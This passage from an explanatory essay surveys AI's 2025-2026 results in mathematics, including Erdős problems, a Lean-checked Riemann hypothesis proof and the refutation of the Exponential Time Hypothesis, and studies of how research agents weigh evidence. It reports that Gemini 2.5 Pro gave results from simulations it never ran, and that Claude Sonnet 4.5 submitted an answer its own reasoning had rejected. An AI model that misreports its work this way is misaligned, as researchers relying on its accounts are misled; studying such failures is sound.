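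The historical test is still worth running as models improve, using training data that ends early in 1907 and includes German and French physics. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a general version that covers other breakthroughs. The model should be able to request experiments that were possible at the time, and it should have to choose its own best theory, because people who search thousands of outputs for one that sounds like Einstein are doing the recognizing themselves. Explaining Mercury's orbit would be weak evidence, since the 43-arcsecond discrepancy was already in the literature. A better check is whether the model can predict how far the Sun bends starlight that grazes it. Newton's theory, applied to particles of light, gives about 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's first attempt in 1911 gave 0.83. General relativity gives 1.75, a figure that appears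 in no text from before 1907.

Neither test shows whether AI can overturn a current scientific consensus. To find out, researchers could use a public register that Bisht and colleagues propose, in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it. They could collect the hypotheses that most experts rejected at the time, from both models and people, and check ten years later which had entered the textbooks. If the models' rejected hypotheses had succeeded about as often as the scientists' own, Wolf would have to withdraw his complaint that models are yes-men. He would have been right if the models had registered hardly any such hypotheses, or if nearly all of them had failed.

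## Does success in mathematics carry over to the natural sciences?

A proof settles whether an unpopular idea in mathematics is right, so mathematicians don't have to wait ten years to find out. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in the laboratory sciences. In October 2025, the most widely shared claim of an AI breakthrough in mathematics was discredited almost immediately. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

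### From forgotten papers to new proofs

Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" there. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions.

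Finding a forgotten proof is useful, as Swanson's search for unconnected papers was, but it is a different skill from proving something, and even careful people confused the two. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

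Barreto and Price succeeded ten days later with a problem about divisibility, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

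The first historically important result came on May 20, 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a suitably scaled square grid. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found a better arrangement, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

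On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some of the proofs used familiar methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks in the "deeply creative" solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems.

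Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no such $\delta$ exists. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

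Experts had generally believed both the unit distance conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results therefore weaken Wolf's complaint that language models are yes-men, at least in a field where a proof can show that the experts were wrong.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, estimates the number of primes up to $x$, and the hypothesis limits how far the true number, $\pi(x)$, can be from the estimate:

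$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

where $C$ is a constant. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker limit of roughly $x^{7/8}$. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the October result allows the estimate to be wrong by $10^{21}$, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only $10^{12}$.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. They built on an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for an analogous problem about polynomials. To show that a set contains few points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at all of them. If a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ points,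 then

$$mN \le d, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

and more repetition gives a tighter limit. But finding repeated zeros requires derivatives, and whole numbers have none.

Alpöge noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work toward a comparable situation for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. He singled out a step that uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested applying them in a chain, with each lift serving as one more repetition. For a weighted count of primes and their powers up to $X$, the chain would be about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts long. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16, although he and Claude had been doing mathematics together for months.

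### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge's attempt at a written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Mathematicians have also used Lean to build Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

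Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI proof in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them all within a day of the announcement:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
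- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement? Two comparison programs confirmed that it does, which rules out a trick such as redefining a term to make the theorem trivial.
- Is every step valid? Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted them all. Two of the checkers come with their own proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

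Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that six kernels accepted it after five hours.

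A Lean check covers only the formal proof, and an AI's English explanation of the proof can fail to match it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. One might suspect that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's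 October release was 21%.

### The cost of checking

A proof checker gives reinforcement learning the quick, reliable score it needs, and a model working on an open problem can use the same checker to search for a proof. Checking the whole Riemann proof took hours, but a long proof consists of many smaller results called lemmas, and the checker can verify a short one in seconds. It can therefore catch a failed lemma before the model builds more lemmas on it.

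Chemists have nothing like this. To predict whether a new material will conduct ions, they can run a quantum-chemistry calculation, which estimates the energies of the material's electrons and often takes hours. To find out for certain, they have to make the material, which can take months. The table uses typical times to show how these delays affect a search through 1,000 candidates.

| Check | Time for one candidate | Time for 1,000, one after another | Can a wrong candidate pass? |
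|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker on a short lemma | 10 seconds | About 3 hours | Almost never |
| Quantum-chemistry calculation | 5 hours | About 7 months | Yes, because the calculation is approximate |
| Synthesis and measurement | 3 months | 250 years | Yes, through impurities or faulty measurements |

A company can shorten the second search by renting a thousand computers, but it would have difficulty hiring that many chemists who know how to handle the same family of compounds.

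Errors in a test can do more damage than delays. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 materials and ten of them would work. A calculation that passes 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones will pass nine good materials and about 500 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the materials that pass would work, and synthesizing them all would take more than 120 laboratory-years. If developers use the same calculation as a reward, they will reward the model over 50 times as often for a bad material that passes as for a real conductor. Biomedicine has the same problem, as Zitnik points out, because its test feedback is noisy as well as slow.

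Lean only partly explains AI's success in mathematics. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, so the model also produced plenty of good mathematics in ordinary prose. But the Lean proofs have been more reliable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had failed. Prose proofs also take a long time to read. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by AI, that no human would ever read.

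Mathematics has two other advantages besides easy checking. Proofs consist of symbols, which suit language models better than the continuous data LeCun worries about, and mathematicians write down far more of what a newcomer needs than experimenters do. All three explanations predict success in mathematics, so it is hard to tell from that success how much easy checking matters. A better test is a laboratory task that involves messy materials and plenty of unwritten know-how but ends with a quick and accurate measurement. If AI does well there, easy checking probably matters most.

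### Marcus and the limits of a special case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but argued that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he emphasizes that an exceptional mathematician guided Claude throughout. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people over several years. Biology and robotics have no such library, and formal verification is hard in those fields. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, which led to little outside chess.

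His point about human guidance holds for the Riemann proof but not for AI mathematics in general. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarizes, and the Claude model that found the core algorithm for 3-SAT had no human input. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while models of the same family as Alpöge's also write software and design proteins that bind to their targets.

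Marcus's argument about Lean and Mathlib is stronger. The best comparison in biology is AlphaFold, which learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined and published over about half a century. It too succeeded where people had already built a large, reliable public resource, and few areas of biology have one.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had taught mathematicians no general lessons. The shorter version partly answers this objection, but nobody fully understands it yet either. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright.

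*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, argues that proofs have traditionally been arguments that mathematicians can grasp and share. Anyone with enough training can in principle check such a proof without trusting anybody else. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that these proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. But people who can follow an argument can also repair it and use its ideas elsewhere, whereas people who accept the AI's Lean proof have to take a computer's word for it.

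The mathematician David Bessis had made a similar argument in April. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes one of his best theorems, which was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing the concepts to express it. AI's recent successes mostly test a different ability, since people had precisely stated nearly all of the famous problems long before any model worked on them. Natural scientists seldom start with such a precise question.

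Understanding a result matters less when the result is a medical treatment. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed explanation of how they cause unconsciousness, because they could see that patients felt no pain. An unexplained theorem has fewer immediate uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to follow once people had understood the new ideas or left that work to AI too. If mathematicians need years to understand one proof, physics and engineering may be slow to benefit.

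### Anything you can definitely test

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the opposite conclusion to Marcus. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This worried him because it includes making AI better at improving AI. He also thought the proof removed a reason to discount AI's progress in mathematics. When AI solved less famous problems, one could suspect that those problems happened to be easy for machines, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Forecasters had still expected a proof only in the 2030s.

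Many scientific questions can't be tested definitively. A chemist can test definitively whether a molecule dissolves, but a doctor testing whether a drug slows a disease needs hundreds of patients and gets an estimate with a margin of error. Both questions are testable, but only the first allows anything like the number of attempts that are possible in a proof search.

Skills learned where answers are easy to test might still carry over to work where they are not. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues looked at more than 20 open models that had been given further training for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little in other areas. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Imitating worked solutions often made it lose general abilities, but reinforcement learning also improved its performance on scientific questions and other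 tasks. This suggests that practice with checkable problems can teach habits of reasoning that help elsewhere. But a scientific question with a known answer is much more like a mathematics problem than an experiment is, so the study supports only the first step of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, consists of several agents built on the language model Gemini. The agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them through one-on-one debates. These debates serve the same purpose as a proof checker in mathematics, but the judges are language models, which can rank a persuasive hypothesis above a true one.

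Its best-known success concerns how genes spread among bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had found nearly identical pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, in different bacterial species and wanted to know how the DNA moved from one species to another. A cf-PICI can build the shell that carries its DNA but needs a tail from a virus to get into a cell. The Imperial group had discovered by experiment, but had not yet published, that the tailless shells leave the cell and pick up tails from viruses that infect other species. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

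The researchers gave the question to the AI co-scientist, and two days later it ranked this explanation first among five. News reports contrasted the two days with the roughly ten years the group had spent on the problem. The comparison is unfair because the group spent those years discovering the elements, working out the right question and doing the experiments.

New Scientist soon raised the more serious objection that the AI co-scientist had access to a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title already said that these elements steal tails from viruses to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the elements took tails only from viruses in the same cell, so the AI had to make one further step, to tails from other species. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were in the literature, but pointed out that they were scattered. People had chosen the problem and already done the experiment,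 and the AI contributed a correct guess that specialists had needed years to reach. The guess is impressive, but nobody can work out a success rate from one case.

In a second test, Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the AI co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. His laboratory tested three of its suggestions and two of his own choices on small pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Two of the AI's three drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of his did. Five drugs are far too few to show that the AI chooses better than Peltz, but this time nobody knew the answers beforehand.

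### Robin and the eye drug

FutureHouse's Robin went further: it also interpreted experimental results and used them to plan the next experiments. The researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away the debris that light-sensing cells shed. It then suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analyzed the data.

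One drug in the first round, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, worked. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug affects, and found increased activity in one that helps cells export fats. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells clear away more debris than the first drug had. FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease, and that the project took about two and a half months.

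The idea was new in a limited sense. Scientists had already studied ROCK inhibitors in the eye, and Robin connected this known type of drug to a plausible mechanism and found a suitable member of the type, which is ordinary but useful drug repurposing. However, better debris removal in a dish may not protect patients' sight.

### Where laboratory tests are quick

Some of the best-confirmed laboratory results of 2026 come from work in which a machine can test many candidates and measure each one. In February, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported an attempt to lower the cost of making proteins in a test tube with the contents of broken-up cells. The companies' researchers chose the goal, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them. People kept the robots supplied and fixed problems with the procedure. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures,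 and the cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram from the previous best of $698. The new recipe is a real improvement, but the companies demonstrated it with one fluorescent protein that is easy to measure.

Two other strong results of the year, Claude's protein designs and the paclitaxel mixtures from Bannigan's automated laboratory, also depended on quick measurements. In all three projects, people set the goal and the AI improved something scientists already knew how to measure.

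Protein synthesis in a test tube can help distinguish easy checking from other explanations for AI's success in mathematics. The chemistry is messy and continuous, and many details of how to do it well are probably unwritten. AI still made rapid progress in the Ginkgo project once robots could test thousands of mixtures, which fits the view that fast, reliable feedback matters most. However, older optimization programs without built-in knowledge of chemistry can also do well under these conditions, and the project did not run one alongside GPT-5 for comparison.

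The researchers in the Ginkgo project directly measured what they wanted to reduce, the cost of a gram of protein, so a lower cost was a success whatever the reason for it. Robin's measurement was a proxy for something that takes years to observe.

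## Do research agents weigh evidence as scientists do?

When the only quick measurement is a proxy, as it was for Robin, researchers have to work out what each result means and drop the ideas it contradicts, rather than just try to improve a number. Most tests of AI in science record only whether the final answer was right. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reached their answers. It concluded that the agents could carry out scientific procedures but did not reason as scientists should.

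### Eight kinds of problem

The researchers gave agents problems in eight areas. Four mostly involve following a known procedure: simulating molecules, building computer models of surfaces with a molecule attached, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. Three require the agent to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the wiring of a network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls in between.

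GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B were each tested in two simple scaffolds. One, ReAct, has the model write out its thoughts before each tool call. The other uses the standard tool-call interface and doesn't ask for an explanation. Across more than 25,000 runs, agents did best where the procedure was clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every surface-building task, but it identified the ions in solution in only 60% of runs on the easiest solutions and 28% on the hardest.

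### A good run and a bad one

In the ion task, the agent has a limited volume of solution. It can add reagents, filter off solids, measure acidity and run flame tests, each of which uses a milliliter. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, while the hardest has at least 15, some of which react alike.

Suppose the agent must work out which one of silver, lead and mercury(I) is present. It adds hydrochloric acid and a white solid forms, as it would with any of the three. In a good run, the agent guesses silver and adds ammonia, which should dissolve the solid if the guess is right. The solid doesn't change. The agent rules out silver, and mercury too, because ammonia would have turned a mercury solid black. It now suspects lead and checks by adding chromate to a fresh portion of the sample. A yellow solid forms, where silver would have given a red one, and the agent answers lead.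 In a bad run, the agent also sees that the solid hasn't dissolved in ammonia, but decides the ammonia was too weak and answers silver.

The researchers classed each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment about what a result means, a belief update, or a commitment to an answer. They then linked the steps that depended on one another. In the good run, the agent uses evidence from the ammonia test to change its hypothesis from silver to lead, then tests the new hypothesis. In the bad run, the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, but the agent doesn't update its belief.

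Some real runs were just as bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, but didn't use the list to narrow down its later guesses.

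### How often agents ignored evidence

The researchers labeled about 620 runs, all from the ReAct scaffold because its runs include written reasoning. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these runs and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They never updated a belief in 71%, and revised one because of contrary evidence in 26%. They ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The pattern was similar whether a task required following a procedure or investigating something unknown.

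| Share of runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Identified the ions (easiest version, ReAct) | 60% | 6% | 16% |

The figures for ignored evidence are less damning than they look, because a run counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, which is more likely in longer runs. If an agent overlooks a share $q$ of its results, the chance that it overlooks at least one of $n$ is $1-(1-q)^n$. An agent that overlooks one result in 18 will therefore miss at least one in 68% of runs with 20 results. The labeling rules also treat every response from a tool as evidence, apparently including the reply to a routine command such as copying a file. This may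 explain why agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on the procedural tasks, where they were generally most successful.

The figures on revising beliefs are more informative, although an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest and most successful of the three models, revised its beliefs after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o, which was a year older. That gives some reason to expect later models to improve further.

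Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labeling. Three experts checked its labels on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more than they agreed with one another. But people checking existing labels notice a wrong link more easily than a missing one, and evidence counts as "ignored" when a link is missing. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, while the average ion run contained 39 messages from the agent alone. If an agent used a result 25 messages later, Claude could easily have missed the connection.

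Both Claude's labels and expert annotation support the general finding. In a separate exercise, experts marked up 773 runs by hand and found 1,465 places where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in anything new.

A harder problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares such reasoning to a client who is asked by a fitness trainer over the phone to do ten crunches and makes the right noises without moving. He points out that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still get right answers. An agent may therefore use a result without mentioning it, or write a careful update after it has already settled on its answer.

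Ríos-García and colleagues also had no human scientists do the same tasks, so they compared agents with a textbook ideal that working chemists may not meet either. Jonathan Fugelsang, Kevin Dunbar and colleagues observed molecular biology laboratories and reported in 2004 that more than half of the results were unexpected and that scientists usually blamed the method first. The scientists were often right to do so, because experiments fail for many mundane reasons. But labeling transcripts of their meetings the way the agents' transcripts were labeled might also have revealed plenty of ignored evidence.

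### Why reliability falls over repeated trials

An agent that identifies the ions in 60% of runs can make useful suggestions, but a laboratory that relies on its answers needs it to be right every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

This is a much stricter standard than pass@k, the chance of at least one success.

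| Success rate in one run | At least one of 4 succeeds | All 4 succeed | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 96% | 90% |

One success is enough for a mathematician with a proof checker, but a hospital laboratory that can't check each answer needs the last column.

In the ion and spectrum tasks, the chance that every run succeeded fell below 5% within four to six runs. This is partly because the researchers chose tasks that agents had solved between 20% and 80% of the time. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, its chance of succeeding every time is 6% over four runs and 3% over five. An agent that always solved half of its tasks and always failed the other half would also average 50%, but its average chance of succeeding every time would stay at 50% over any number of runs. Such an agent would be much easier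 to work with, because people could learn which tasks to give it.

### How much the scaffold matters

The researchers wanted to know whether a better scaffold could fix these problems. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions in each field, some about knowledge and others about reasoning, and estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

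Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If $a$ is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance is 88%.

They then used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They concluded that better scaffolds alone would not fix the agents' reasoning.

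The researchers also started agents partway through earlier runs. When the task was to train a program to predict a material's properties, starting with one or two steps from a successful run was enough to help. On the ion and spectrum tasks, agents improved only if they took over a successful run one or two steps before its end, when little reasoning remained. Starting them near the end of a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less, so they rarely recovered from earlier mistakes.

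But the 1.5% depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were both minimal. The researchers deliberately left out scaffolds that plan ahead, summarize earlier work or have several agents criticize one another. Testing three equally good models in very different scaffolds might have produced the opposite result.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, found a much larger benefit from a scaffold. Their scaffold keeps a tree of hypotheses, compares each one with all the results so far, and has the model update its confidence in each. When the model needs a new hypothesis, it must propose four and choose one. The test problems included simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, recovered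 46.6% of the laws with ReAct and 60.9% with the new scaffold. The share of runs in which it recognized a conflict with the evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

The researchers then removed parts of the scaffold one after another. Removing the choice among several hypotheses hurt performance most on the physics problems, while removing the belief updates hurt it most on a set of enzyme problems. So failing to update beliefs was a handicap, but a shortage of good hypotheses could be just as serious. Two other models also improved on both sets of problems, so the 1.5% is a poor guide to what scaffolds can achieve.

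### Newer models can update when something makes them

All three models in the original study are now well behind the best. Science News noted that no one had yet run the test on agents built on reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B produces reasoning before it answers, but 41% of its runs contained malformed output such as broken commands, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

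The closest thing to a replication on a newer model is Takahara and Mizoguchi's *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026). They asked agents built on GPT-5.5 which crystal structures a simulation program prefers for a family of oxides, and why. They ran each type of agent three times and labeled the steps in a similar way. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Another agent kept a register in which each hypothesis had a probability that only recorded evidence could change. It could declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. This agent usually updated its beliefs after new evidence.

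This is partly by design, since the register exists to record updates. Takahara and Mizoguchi also did not test whether the agent's conclusions matched real materials. Across three research questions, no hypothesis that started above 70% lost out. The agent may have judged its own ideas well, or it may have tested the ones it favored too gently.

Another group measured updating against an exact standard. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after evidence $e$:

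$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

In the ion example, suppose the agent starts with 60% for silver, 30% for lead and 10% for mercury(I). If the solution contains silver, the solid has a 5% chance of surviving the ammonia unchanged, which could happen if the ammonia is weak. The chance is 90% for lead and 5% for mercury(I). Once the solid survives unchanged, lead should rise to about 89% and silver fall to about 10%. The agent in the bad run was right that weak ammonia was possible, but gave that explanation far too much weight.

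Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models problems of this kind about invented proteins, with eight possible classes and six experiments to choose from. Models that answered without reasoning ended up at least 30 percentage points less confident in the correct class than an ideal reasoner. With reasoning switched on, the open model Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner. A harder version needed numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but reported results from simulations it had never run. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the ideal.

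These problems supplied every probability, and the task was to update them. In a real laboratory, a chemist has to notice that the result matters and then estimate how likely weak ammonia is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test closer to real science because it uses summaries of biological studies. But the test poses every hypothesis as a yes-or-no question, and exactly half of the hypotheses are true.

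The experiments with GPT-5.5 and with the invented proteins suggest that newer models can weigh evidence but do not always do so. This should be easier to fix than a lack of ability, since a scaffold can prompt models to weigh evidence and developers can train them to do it. Three runs per agent are too few to show how often current models fail to do so.

### A small gain and shared mistakes

At the end of 2025, progress on scientific questions seemed to be slowing. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, had experts break real research projects into typical tasks, then write or select 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 averaged 65.8% and its predecessor o3 62.7%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. GPT-5 did clearly worse than o3 on eight of the 43 task types. It scored 85% on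 planning chemical syntheses but 23% on working out structures from NMR spectra. Giving it more time to reason than the medium setting allows barely helped.

Song and colleagues saw this as a sign of diminishing returns from larger models and longer reasoning. But OpenAI released the two models only four months apart, so a three-point gain is weak evidence about the longer trend. Extra computing power still helped on the hardest questions. On 86 of these, the standard models all scored below 12%, while GPT-5-pro, which cost twelve times as much, scored 22.4%.

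The shared mistakes may be a more lasting problem. Models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. On 22 questions about making porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, the four models averaged about 78%, and all of them got the same four questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, all four would have failed together on about 0.2% of questions, not 18%. Taking a vote among models therefore helps little on the hardest questions. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data are responsible, which would also fit the similarity of different models' hypotheses. However, some questions are harder for every model, and an error in the answer key would make all of them look wrong at once.

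Later models have been scored on other tests, including Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which consists of 70 tasks from researchers' own work. GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 63.3% and Fable 5.1 40%. In the spring, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, found that GPT-5.5 had raised the best scores on skills such as coding and data analysis, though whole research projects remained much harder. These tests measure what agents produce, so an agent can score well on them and still treat evidence carelessly.

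### Does a sound result need a sound process?

Kevin Jablonka, who worked on the study of eight domains, told Science News that people typically can't trust a scientific result unless they trust the process behind it. He and his colleagues draw on the philosophical idea that knowledge requires good grounds as well as a true belief. An agent that guesses among three ions is right a third of the time, and scoring only the answers doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from careful work. The difference shows up later, when someone without an answer key gives the agent an unfamiliar solution to analyze.

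The opposite view goes back at least to 1938, when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist arrives at an idea from how it is justified, and argued that only the justification matters to whether we should accept it. Lean checked Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any information about how they had found its steps. In one project set by Song and colleagues, models found the best metal compounds among millions of candidates even though they did badly on questions about such compounds. A chemist can measure those compounds without knowing how the models chose them.

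People have also reached correct results by doubtful means. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was within 1% of the modern one. He wrote that he had included every oil drop he studied over 60 days, but his notebooks record dozens that he left out. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, later measurements moved only slowly toward the modern value, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's.

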